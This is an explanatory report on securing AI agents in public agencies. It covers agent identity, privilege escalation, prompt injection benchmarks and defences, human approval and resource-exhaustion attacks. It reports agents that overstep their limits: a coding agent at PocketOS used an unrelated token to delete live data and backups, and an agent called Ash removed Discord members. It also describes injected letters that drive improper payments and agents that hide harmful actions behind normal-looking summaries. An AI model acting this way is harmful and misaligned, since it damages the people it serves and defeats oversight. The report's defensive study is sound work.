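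Google's Agent2Agent protocol, published in April 2025, lets agents find each other through Agent Cards, files that list what an agent can do and how others should authenticate to it. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) explains that other agents use the card to decide whether to give its owner a task. It argues that these relationships carry real access rights but lack accountability that anyone can verify cryptographically. If an agent relies on the card's description alone, an impostor can deceive it by copying a trusted agent's card.

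In such cases, nobody has checked that the publisher is the organisation the name suggests, or that the software is the version the agency reviewed. The guidance recommends an approved list of tools and versions, with regular checks that they are still secure. It gives no real example of squatting, so the evidence for this threat is weaker than for token theft.

### How an agent can prove its identity

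The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that developers build each agent as a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates. The benefits agency could do this in five steps:

1. The agency creates a pair of mathematically linked keys for the agent. The private key stays on the agent's computer, ideally in hardware that can use it but cannot export it. The agency enters the public key in a registry, with the agent's name, role and owner.
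2. When the agent starts, its computer sends the identity service evidence that it is running the approved code. The service then issues a certificate, a signed statement that links the agent's name to its public key.
3. When a caseworker starts a task, the agent sends the identity service proof of her sign-in and of its own identity. It receives an access token that lists them both.
4. When the agent contacts the tax agency, each side uses its certificate and private key to prove its identity to the other.
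5. The tax agency refuses the request if the agent is not in the registry, or if the token belongs to a different key from the one that opened the connection.

The mutual proof in step 4 is called mutual TLS. TLS is the protocol that secures web connections, and normally only the server presents a certificate. A bank's customer can tell that she has reached the bank, but the bank has to ask her to log in. With mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and uses its private key to sign data from the start of the connection. A thief who copies only the certificate cannot produce that signature.

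The guidance recommends mutual TLS for all calls between agents and services "to ensure non-repudiation", meaning that a sender cannot later deny a request. Mutual TLS does not ensure this by itself, because it shows the tax agency who is on the connection but does not leave a signed copy of each request that the agency could show to somebody else. The guidance separately recommends signing commands, which would provide that signed copy.

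A system that uses the registry refuses every agent and key not listed in it, whereas a system without one may accept any agent whose credential looks valid. The guidance also advises organisations to compare the registry regularly with the agents that are running, which should reveal any that staff have started without approval.

#### Tokens that work only with the right key

Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. Two standards from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) tie a token to the agent's key.

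RFC 8705 (2020) uses mutual TLS. The identity service puts a hash of the agent's certificate in the token. The hash is a short value that in practice no other certificate will produce. The tax agency hashes the certificate used on the connection and refuses the request if the two values differ.

RFC 9449 (2023) is for systems where mutual TLS is impractical, for instance because a gateway ends the encrypted connection before the request reaches the application. For every request, the agent signs a proof that contains the request type, the address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The receiver checks the signature against the key that the token specifies. The proof doesn't cover the content of the request, so it would not reveal that somebody had altered a payment amount in transit.

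Either standard would have made Drift's tokens useless without the matching private keys, but the intruder could have taken those too if Drift had stored them beside the tokens. Keeping the keys in hardware that cannot export them prevents copying, although an intruder who controls the agent's computer can still use them there.

#### Tokens that name the user and the agent

RFC 8693 (2020), another IETF standard, covers the exchange in step 3. The agent sends a subject token representing the caseworker and an actor token representing itself. The identity service checks that the agent may act for her and returns a new token.

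RFC 8693 allows two kinds of token. In impersonation, the new token identifies only the caseworker, which recreates the problem of the borrowed login. In delegation, the token also has an actor field that identifies the agent. Support for RFC 8693 does not guarantee delegation, so an agency has to require it. If the agent passes the task to another agent, the new token can identify both agents, one nested inside the other, but this does not determine how much of the caseworker's authority the second agent should receive.

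#### Proof of the running code

A genuine key doesn't prove an agent's identity if someone has replaced the program that uses it. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore recommends attestation, which verifies that an agent is running the expected, unmodified code. Typically, a security chip or the cloud platform hashes the software as it loads, then signs the hash. The identity service issues a certificate only if the hash matches that of the approved version.

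Attestation covers only what the hash includes. SPIFFE, an open standard that gives running programs cryptographic identities, can establish which machine or software container is running. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi et al., 2026) points out that SPIFFE does not establish which model is running or whether the agent behaves as it should. If a contractor hosts the model, the agency's own software could pass every check while sending its text to a model that the contractor had changed. The agency would need separate evidence from the contractor, or at least a contract that requires the contractor to announce changes.

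Ramil and colleagues propose detecting when an agent's model has been switched by comparing the agent's behaviour over time with a recorded profile. Their proofs that this works depend on stated assumptions, and a benefits agent's behaviour may also change for innocent reasons, such as a new kind of form.

### A token for the benefits agent

Suppose that at 9.05 the caseworker asks the agent to update an award, and the agent receives a one-hour token. The table shows the token's fields, with their usual technical names, and what the tax agency can check when the agent requests the claimant's earnings.

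| Field | Value | What the tax agency checks |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (iss) | Benefits agency identity service | The signature on the token matches this service's public key |
| Subject (sub) | Caseworker 2217 | Nothing directly: it relies on the issuer and logs the value |
| Actor (act) | Benefits agent 07 | The agent is in the registry and matches the certificate on the connection |
| Audience (aud) | Tax agency earnings service, benefits payment system | Its own service is on the list |
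| Scope (scope) | Read earnings, change award | The request is to read earnings |
| Claim (a custom field) | Claim 48213 and the claimant's taxpayer number | The request concerns this taxpayer |
| Issued and expires (iat, exp) | 9.05 and 10.05 | The token has not expired |
| Key confirmation (cnf) | Hash of agent 07's certificate | The hash matches the certificate on the connection |
| Token ID (jti) | A unique number | Nothing: it logs the number so that the two agencies can match their records |

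Suppose a thief finds a copy of the token at 9.30 and sends it to the tax agency from another computer. The signature, audience, scope and expiry time are correct, but the request fails because the thief cannot open a connection with agent 07's certificate without the agent's private key. Without the key confirmation field, the thief could have read this claimant's earnings until the token expired 35 minutes later. If the thief changes the taxpayer number to look up somebody else, the signature no longer matches.

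The tax agency needs this token only to answer an earnings query, but the token also allows a change to the award. The key confirmation field should stop an intruder at the tax agency from using it to make that change. A separate token for each system would give further protection but would require a second exchange.

### The limit of authentication

Authentication proves which agent is calling, but not that the agent's instructions are legitimate. If a prompt injection in the claimant's letter leads the agent to raise her award to the maximum, every check in the table still succeeds, because the request comes from the genuine agent and the token covers this claim.

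Shapira and colleagues also describe a similar case, in which a researcher persuaded the agent Ash to save a link to a shared document of rules that the researcher could still edit. The researcher later added a list of banned members, and when asked to enforce the bans, Ash removed people from the Discord server. Checking the agent's identity would not have revealed a problem, because the requests did come from Ash.

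The Australian Signals Directorate recommends signing authorised commands and checking that nobody has altered the definition of a task. The benefits agent's software could then verify that the caseworker's instruction had arrived unchanged. But the letter would still reach the model in the same block of text as the instruction, and the agency must accept some letters that no official has signed. It therefore also needs to limit what a correctly identified agent can do.

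### Central registries and decentralised identifiers

Within one agency, it is fairly clear who should keep the registry. But when the benefits agent contacts the tax agency, neither agency controls the other, so they need a shared way to recognise each other's agents. They could use a central registry run by one body for the whole government, or decentralised identifiers (DIDs), a World Wide Web Consortium standard.

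With a decentralized identifier (DID), the agent's owner creates a pair of keys and derives an identifier from the public key. The identifier leads to a document that lists the agent's public keys and contact points, and the agent proves that it controls the identifier by signing with the private key. No registrar has to issue the identifier. Ramil and colleagues, who propose their own scheme based on DIDs, argue that central registration suits lasting accounts but not agents, because people can copy and retire agents at machine speed across platforms that distrust each other and have no registrar in common.

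This argument is weaker for agencies of the same government. Ramil and colleagues assume an open system with no trusted intermediary, and take their examples from financial trading. A benefits agency and a tax agency know each other's identities, and their government can appoint a registrar for both.

Anyone can create a valid DID at almost no cost, and Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can do so. A DID shows that the same key holder has returned, but not that the holder belongs to the benefits agency. For that, the agent needs a verifiable credential, which is a statement signed by the benefits agency. The tax agency then has to know which signing key belongs to the benefits agency, so the two agencies still need a trusted list of some kind.

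The two approaches put the costs in different places:

| | Central registry | Decentralised identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | The government funds one registry and each agency connects to it | Each agency needs software to issue and check credentials, and staff to protect its signing keys |
| Adding an agent | The agency waits for the registrar to enter it | The agency issues a credential itself |
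| Withdrawing an agent | The registrar removes one entry | The agency publishes the withdrawal, and every receiving agency has to check for it |
| If something fails | An outage could stop agents across government, and an intruder could enrol false agents for any agency | An intruder who steals one agency's signing key can create false agents for that agency |

If agencies adopt neither a central registry nor decentralized identifiers (DIDs), each pair of agencies will have to make its own arrangement. Twenty agencies would need up to 190 arrangements, compared with 20 connections to a central registry. DIDs avoid these pairwise arrangements only if all 20 agencies accept the same form of credential and the same list of signing keys.

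A mixed arrangement looks best for a single government. Each agency would register its own agents, and a central body would keep only the list of agencies' signing keys, which changes far less often than the agents do. Ordinary certificates can support this without the blockchain that decentralized identifier (DID) systems generally use to publish identifiers and revocations. DIDs are more useful where no common authority exists, for instance between countries or when a citizen's own agent contacts an agency. The Australian Signals Directorate lists managed identity services, DIDs and conventional certificate systems as options without ranking them.

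In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposes a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence to show how existing identity standards can apply to agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the paper raises the question of how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with limited human supervision.

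The paper, which Galluzzo co-wrote, drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference talk announcement *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The centre has since released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The centre's projects usually produce example designs built from commercial products, which agencies may copy but do not have to follow.

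## How agents gain more privilege than they were given

Once the tax agency has confirmed that a request comes from the benefits agent, it still has to decide what the agent may do. Privilege escalation can come about in four main ways:

- The agency gives the agent too much access from the start.
- The agent's access accumulates across systems through a series of grants that each looked reasonable.
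- Somebody with few rights induces the agent to use its greater rights for them. Security engineers call an agent in this position a confused deputy.
- An agent passes a task to another agent, which carries it out with more authority than the first agent had.

### Grants that are too broad from the start

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance gives two everyday examples of broad permissions: a calendar assistant that can read everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Broad permissions are tempting because narrow ones require somebody to predict what the agent will need, and each missing permission stops the agent in the middle of a task.

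The database deletion at the software company PocketOS shows that overly broad permissions can cause harm without an attacker. It happened on 24 April 2026 according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, though IT Brew places it in May. A Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing.

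According to a summary on the website Bubbles, the agent then ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but Railway, its hosting provider, also accepted it for deleting live data and did not ask for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume.

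This account comes mainly from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He blames Cursor and Railway, so he has an interest in how readers assign responsibility. He also relies partly on an explanation the agent wrote afterwards, which may not give the real cause because a model generates such explanations in the same way as any other text. The token's excessive scope is more certain, because Railway could check it against its own settings.

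An agent's real permissions include those granted by every credential in the files it can read, so an agency can't find them all by reviewing only the agent's own account. Such a review would have missed the token at PocketOS.

### Access that accumulates across systems

An agent can also become too powerful even if no single grant is excessive. Suppose the benefits agent starts with the right to change awards. In March the agency lets it update addresses, because claimants keep writing in about house moves. In June it gains the right to change bank details to deal with returned payments. The agent can now raise an award, redirect the money to a new account and send the notification letter to a different address. Many agencies would avoid giving one clerk all three powers, but this agent received them one at a time, without anyone deciding that it should have all three.

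Kurtz and Krawiecka describe the same problem within a single task, where a series of individually authorised steps can produce a result that nobody approved. A system that checks each request separately will not detect this. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, lists such "unsafe action chains" as a separate threat.

One remedy is just-in-time access, in which the agent receives a right when a task needs it and loses it when the task ends. Kurtz and Krawiecka aim for an agent that holds no access rights between tasks. The agency also has to review combinations of rights whenever it adds a new one. Just-in-time access does not remove information the agent has already saved in memory, so the agency needs to limit what the agent carries from one claim to the next.

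### The confused deputy

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance illustrates the confused deputy problem with an agent that installs software updates and can write to any file on an organisation's devices. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The insider is not in the IT group allowed to delete those logs, but the agent has permission, and nothing checks who it is acting for, so it deletes them.

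A longer scenario in the guidance leads from a minor tool to an approved payment:

1. An organisation uses an agent to manage purchase approvals and correspondence with vendors. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it deploys the agent.
2. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust its actions.
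3. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses in its work.
4. Through this tool, the attacker sends the agent carefully worded requests, and the agent carries them out with its own rights.
5. The agent changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. The logs look normal, because they show a trusted agent doing its usual work.

The scenario is hypothetical, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. It does show why a tool's own permissions are a poor guide to its risk. The tool was useful to the attacker even though it never had the right to approve a payment.

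Securing that tool better would have closed one route, but the attacker could have looked for another among the agent's other tools. The organisation would have been better protected by limiting the agent to preparing payments for a person to approve, or by having the financial system reject any payment without a matching purchase order.

### Delegation that widens authority

Suppose the benefits agent cannot read bank statements but can ask for help from a fraud-checking agent that can. If the fraud agent answers every question, the benefits agent has in effect gained access to the statements, although no administrator changed its permissions. Anyone who hijacks the benefits agent gains the same access.

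The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance warns that a compromise can spread in this way between agents that fully trust each other. It advises organisations to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, and to give each delegation an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.

### A rule for allowing actions

A system can block much of this by asking three questions about each request. May the requester take this action? May the agent take it? Does the task cover it? If R is the set of actions open to the requester, A the set open to the agent and T the set that the task covers, then:

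Allowed actions = R ∩ A ∩ T

The symbol ∩ stands for intersection, so the system allows only actions that belong to all three sets.

Delegation needs a further condition, that each grant must be a subset of the one before it. If G₀ is the caseworker's authority, G₁ the part she passes to the benefits agent and G₂ the part that the benefits agent passes to the fraud agent, then:

G₀ ⊇ G₁ ⊇ G₂

This means G₀ contains everything in G₁, and G₁ contains everything in G₂. Authority can stay the same or shrink along the chain, so the last agent cannot do anything the caseworker could not. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, set the same requirement and add that the record must show where each grant came from. Their paper describes a draft architecture without performance tests, but the logic of the requirement does not depend on the rest of the design.

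The condition applies to every part of a grant, including the records it covers, the amounts it allows and its expiry time. During token exchange, the identity service has to compare the old and new grants before it issues the next token. The fraud agent also has to answer under the grant it received. If it uses its own broader rights instead, the chain of subsets has no effect.

The table applies the rule to four requests that the benefits agent sends to the payment system. In each case, a document from a claimant contains text asking for a payment change, and the agent tries to make that change. The agent's own rights let it change any award.

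| Situation | Requester's rights | Task's scope | If only the agent's rights count | Under the full rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A claimant uploads a letter, and the agent files it for her | View her claim and add documents | Add a document to claim 48213 | Allowed | Refused: neither the claimant's rights nor the task covers a payment change |
| A caseworker asks for a summary of the letter | Change awards | Read claim 48213 | Allowed | Refused: the task is read-only |
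| A caseworker asks for an update to claim 48213, but the letter asks for a change to another claim | Change awards | Change the award on claim 48213 | Allowed | Refused: the task does not cover the other claim |
| A caseworker asks for an update to claim 48213, and the letter asks for too high an award on it | Change awards | Change the award on claim 48213 | Allowed | Allowed |

The first case is the simplest form of the confused deputy. The claimant cannot change her own award, so she gets the agent to try, and a payment system that checks only the agent's rights allows the change. To apply the full rule, the payment system needs a token that identifies the claimant as the person the agent is acting for. The agent must not be able to name a requester with more rights instead.

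The same rule would have stopped the deletion at PocketOS. The agent's task was in the staging environment, so deleting live data was outside its scope, regardless of what its token allowed. If the payment system is too old to make these checks, the agency needs to put a policy decision point in front of it and ensure the agent can't bypass that point.

### When the caseworker is deceived

The last row of the table is harder to deal with. Suppose the correct new award is $455 a month, but hidden text in the letter leads the agent to propose $900. The payment system sends the large increase to the caseworker for approval. She reads the agent's summary, which cites the claimant's payslip as support for the new figure, and approves the increase.

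Every check has worked as designed, yet the claimant has obtained a payment she had no right to order. The caseworker acted on false information using her own authority, so she has become a confused deputy too. Narrower permissions cannot solve this, because the caseworker's job requires her to change awards. The agency has to make it harder for the text to mislead the agent and for the agent to mislead the caseworker.

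### Prompt injection and how often it succeeds

Because the model reads instructions and documents together, developers try to prevent prompt injection by labelling a passage as a document and training the model to ignore any commands in it. But the label is only text, and a trained model may still obey the commands, though it is less likely to. A well-designed database program avoids this problem by sending the command and data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command.

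In a direct injection, the user writes the malicious text, while in an indirect injection, the agent reads it in something such as a letter, a web page or a tool's output. Indirect attacks are the greater concern for agencies that process documents from the public. They also succeeded more often in test results that OpenAI published on 3 August 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 3.77% of indirect attacks, compared with about 0.05% of direct attacks from an automated attacker.

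#### A public competition

The security company Gray Swan ran a competition with the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers to test how well people could attack agents indirectly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants, competing for $40,000 in prizes, made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary task, such as checking email, and let the participant write part of the material the agent would read. To succeed, the participant usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply.

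Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 4.8% against agents that call tools, which most resemble the benefits agent, and 2.5% against coding agents.

Agents took the harmful action more often than these rates suggest, because an attack counted as successful only if the agent's reply also concealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts and met the conditions on its reply in roughly half of those. But participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while a claimant writing to a benefits agency would usually know much less. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit for attacks that get only one turn, not as a forecast of real attacks.

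The competition also shows that an agent that has followed a malicious instruction can hide this from the caseworker by giving her a normal-looking summary. She could check the record of its tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that such records are often too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

#### More attempts, more successes

Gray Swan has continued the competition, with rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Newer results also show how much the attacker's budget matters. The table draws on The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's own report on Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026.

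| Model | Test | Success in one attempt | Success in repeated attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark with "very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent using a graphical interface, without added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
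| Muse Spark | Same benchmark as Opus 5 | Not given | 16.5% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same benchmark as Opus 5 | Not given | 20.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |

Results from different tests cannot be compared directly. For example, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it used a graphical interface, an attack succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time. Added safeguards reduced that rate only to 57.1%.

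The figures for Opus 4.5 also show that attempts are not independent. If each had a separate 4.7% chance of success, about 99% of attackers would succeed within 100 attempts (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99), but the measured figure is 63%. Repeated attacks evidently keep failing in some situations and succeed quickly in others, so an agency has to test the agent on its own forms and tasks.

Anthropic's results for Opus 5 are a large improvement. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when the model ran in Anthropic's own software. But these are Anthropic's figures for its own product, and an agency may use the model with different software. Even at a 0.2% success rate, about two of every 1,000 malicious letters would succeed if they were as effective as the benchmark attacks. The same article reports that OpenAI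 has acknowledged prompt injection may never be fully solved.

#### Results in longer tasks and official documents

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 longer computing tasks, with malicious text in places such as files, file names and program output. The agents could run any system command. Across 26,220 runs without added defences, 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average. This rate is much higher than in the competition, but the models included small and older ones, and the agents had unusually broad powers. *INFUSE* also repeated successful attacks in two commercial coding products, where only 22% worked again.

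A more capable model can be less safe. Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, compared with 8.4% against the smaller GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often treated malicious text as a legitimate step to complete before its task, and it still finished the user's work in 94% of the runs under attack. A caseworker therefore cannot conclude from a completed task that the agent is safe.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tests injections in compliance documents, which are closer to government paperwork. The attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% against GPT-4o and more than 83% against each of three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sonnet 5 resisted nearly all attempts to override its instructions or extract data, so it was much weaker against other kinds of attack than its average suggests. An agency that runs a small model on its own computers to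 protect privacy may face a greater risk of injection.

### Filters, training and separation

Developers can try to make the model notice or ignore malicious text. They can also design the agent so that the text has less influence on its actions.

Nguyen and colleagues compared several defences of the first kind on a subset of 20 attacks and up to 10 tasks where agents were most vulnerable. The rates are averages across five models.

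| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Llama Guard, a separate model that screens text | 44.0% |
| Qwen Guard, another screening model | 43.8% |
| Paraphrasing the outside material | 41.9% |
| Marking where outside material begins and ends | 25.7% |
| Explicit instructions to ignore embedded commands | 14.3% |

The screening models performed poorly, probably because their developers built them to catch harmful chat messages. An instruction to raise a payment looks like ordinary office text. Explicit instructions did best, but their effect on useful work varied. They raised the task completion score by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and lowered it by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B. An agency cannot assume that an instruction that works for one model will work for another.

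Training can also help. On Gray Swan's benchmark, 2.0% of attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. But training doesn't guarantee protection. Participants in Gray Swan's competition also broke SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained specifically to resist injection. A good score against a fixed set of attacks may not hold once attackers adapt. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier research in which such attackers got past defences with a reported attack success rate of zero.

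CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), takes the second approach by keeping untrusted text away from the decision about which actions to take. For the benefits agent, it would work roughly as follows:

1. A privileged model receives the caseworker's instruction but not the letter or the payslip. It writes a short program that reads the monthly pay, queries the tax agency, calculates the award and changes claim 48213.
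2. A second model reads the payslip. It has no tools and can only return a value, such as the monthly pay.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the values against fixed rules. One rule might refuse to change an award on the basis of a payslip alone.

Hidden text in the payslip cannot add a step to the program, so it cannot make the agent change another claim. It can still make the second model return the wrong pay figure, as would a forged payslip with no hidden text. The agency therefore needs the rule in step 4, which makes the software compare the payslip with the tax agency's record.

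Agents complete fewer tasks with this protection. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The design works less well when the right action depends on a request in a document, such as when a user tells the agent to handle any request in a letter, because the privileged model cannot plan for a request it has not seen.

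A benefits agency should find this trade-off easier to accept than many businesses would, because most of its work follows set procedures. It can give the agent a fixed plan for each type of claim and send unusual letters to a person. Filters and training are still worth having because they reduce the number of false values that reach the plan, but the agency should not rely on them alone to prevent a letter from causing an improper payment.

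### Human approval

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance recommends that a person approve high-impact actions before an agent carries them out. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because a hijacked agent could otherwise classify its own request as harmless. The guidance suggests sorting actions by their impact, their likelihood and how easily staff can reverse them. A large back payment to a new bank account is a better candidate for approval than a small change to a monthly award, because the money may be gone within hours, whereas staff can usually correct the award the following month.

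Approval protects the agency only if the caseworker has independent information. In the $900 example, she relied on a summary written by the agent she was supposed to check. The payment system should instead show her the current and proposed awards, the payslip itself and the earnings figure from the tax agency. It should also tie her approval to the exact claim, amount and bank account, so the agent cannot change any of them afterwards.

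The usual objection to human approval is that people stop reading when they have to approve too much. Suppose the agency sends every change to its staff, and the agent proposes 2,000 a day. At two minutes each, the reviews would take about 67 hours, a full day's work for roughly nine people. If one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who handles 200 a day will see about one bad proposal a week, so she has good reason to expect the next one to be fine. An attacker can make this worse by flooding her with trivial requests before the harmful one.

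The objection is convincing when every action needs approval, but less so when only a few dangerous ones do. The guidance does not include a limit on how many approvals one person can handle, so each agency has to find out. It could insert known bad requests from time to time and count how many the reviewers reject. If the reviewers approve most of the bad requests, the agency should reduce the number of requests or add automatic checks, and stop counting the approval step as a strong control.

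Attackers can also avoid an approval threshold by splitting a large increase into smaller ones. If only increases of more than $100 need approval, an attacker can ask for $90 twice. The payment system therefore has to add up changes to the same claim over time and limit the total the agent can change in a day without a person's approval.

### Separation of duties and network segmentation

Public bodies have long divided sensitive work so that no single official can both create and approve a payment. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance applies this idea to agents by giving them separate roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator". In the benefits agency, the reader would extract figures from letters but have no access to payments, while the actuator could change awards but would never receive a letter. Software between them would pass on only fixed fields, such as a claim number and a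 monthly wage, and reject any free text.

The division works only if the two agents have different credentials and the payment system refuses the reader's.

The guidance also proposes that several agents approve actions of moderate importance, and that a person also approve the most serious ones. Using several agents gives limited protection because one malicious text can deceive more than one model. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and found that between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the other models. A second agent that reads the same letter may therefore make the same mistake. A program that compares the proposed award with the tax agency's figure, or an agent that never sees the letter, provides a more independent check.

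Network segmentation limits the damage when these controls fail. In one example from the guidance, an attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component used by an agent that sorts customer support requests, then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Cached permissions play a part, but the attack leads to financial fraud because the network has few internal barriers.

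The benefits agent needs connections to the claims system, the payment system, the tax agency's earnings service and the computer that runs its model. The benefits agency's network can block all other connections, which would prevent a hijacked agent from sending claimants' records to an outside server or reaching the systems that handle pensions. But this segmentation does not stop improper requests over permitted connections, so the payment system still has to check who is making a request and what the task covers.

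Backups need separate protection. One command deleted PocketOS's database and the backups in the same volume, and PocketOS recovered data only with Railway's help, according to the AI Incident Database. An agency can avoid depending on such help by keeping backups in a separate part of the network, protected by a credential that is not given to the agent or stored in any file it can read.

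## How agents exhaust computing, money and public services

The controls described so far restrict which actions an agent may take, but not how often it takes them or how much each one costs. A benefits agent that can read only the claim it is handling can still read it 500 times, and the agency pays each time.

Resource abuse takes three forms, which need different defences. An attacker can send an agent material designed to make it do far more work than the task requires. Agents can also waste resources without an attacker by repeatedly replanning a task and passing it to one another. Outsiders' agents can overwhelm a public portal, or the staff behind it, with requests.

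### Inputs that create needless work

Model providers usually charge by the text token (a word or part of a word, not an access token). An agent's software sends the model the whole block of text at every step, so the agency pays for a long document each time. If a claimant's letter contains 20,000 text tokens and stays in that block for 15 calls to the model, it adds 300,000 text tokens of input, though the provider may charge less for repeated text. An agency that runs the model on its own computers avoids this charge, but other claims have to wait while those computers process the letter.

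*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal et al., 2026) concludes that denial of service against agents often comes from the resources each request uses, not the number of requests. One attack it covers, CRABS, uses valid-looking prompts to make a model produce very long reasoning and output. According to *Clawdrain* (2026), CRABS generates these prompts automatically and works in a "black-box" setting, where the attacker cannot see inside the model. Anyone who can write to an agent could therefore try a similar attack.

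The attack can also come through a tool. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered ordinary tools so that each held back its result until the agent had made a series of long, pointless calls. They tested six models on 464 queries. Average output per query rose 65 to 658 times, energy use rose roughly 100 to 560 times, and other work on the same server ran at about half its normal speed.

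The largest multiple is a little misleading because that model normally needed only 87 text tokens per query. The totals under attack, which ranged from about 57,000 to 90,000 per query, are more useful for setting a budget. Zhou and colleagues tested simple one-tool tasks in a simulator, so a live system may behave differently.

The attack succeeded in 76% to 96% of queries, depending on the model and the set of tasks. An attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer was correct, so a caseworker who checked only the answer would have noticed nothing. The monitoring methods tested on the agent's output and actions flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, probably because those methods are designed to detect harmful or off-task content and the attack text looked like part of the job.

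### Callers who want something else

A caller can also waste an agent's time by making requests unrelated to the service. *Aegis* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026) tested this using seven models, on voice agents in a simulated bank call centre, IT support desk and logistics company. An attacking agent played five kinds of caller, such as an impatient customer or a confused older person, and made ten attempts as each, with up to ten exchanges per attempt.

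The table gives the range of success rates across the seven models. The agents could read customer records directly in one version of the test and could only query the database in the other.

| Attack | Agent reads records directly | Agent can only send queries |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past the identity check | 9.2–18.0% | 0% |
| Extracting private data | 13.6–27.8% | 0% |
| Gaining extra privileges | 6.4–27.8% | 3.2–14.8% |
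| Planting false data | 3.6–18.8% | 7.2–15.2% |
| Resource abuse | 36.8–71.8% | 44.8–71.2% |

Restricting access to data stopped the first two attacks but made little difference to resource abuse, because the caller was not seeking data. People playing the attacker succeeded at similar rates, from 37.0% to 73.6%.

Li and colleagues counted resource abuse as successful when the agent took up an unrelated request, such as a maths problem or a joke. They did not test whether callers could overload the system. The bank agent's instructions also told it never to refuse to help, which may have made it more compliant, and models newer than those tested, which included GPT-4o, may stay on task better. Still, the results are a good reason not to rely on the model to end a pointless call. A benefits phone line could limit the length of calls with the agent, whatever the subject, and then transfer the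 caller to a person.

### Agents that keep delegating

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes how waste can start inside a system and then turn into a security breach:

1. An organisation connects planning, retrieval and execution agents closely, and lets them delegate tasks and choose tools without strong checks.
2. A small flaw in the coordination makes the agents replan repeatedly and hand each other vaguely defined subtasks. Tool calls and messages multiply until the system runs short of resources.
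3. Some subtasks fail. Agents fill the gaps with invented results, which other agents accept as true.
4. In this state, an agent picks a malicious or badly configured tool. The tool returns harmful instructions, which compromise a second agent and expose sensitive data.

The scenario is hypothetical, but simple arithmetic shows how quickly the second step can grow. Suppose each agent delegates to b others, down to a depth of d levels. The total number of agent runs, including the first, is:

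1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1)

If each agent delegates three tasks and delegation goes four levels deep, the total is 121 runs. If a flaw makes the system run every delegated task twice, for instance because agents resend a task when the reply is slow, each agent starts six runs instead of three.

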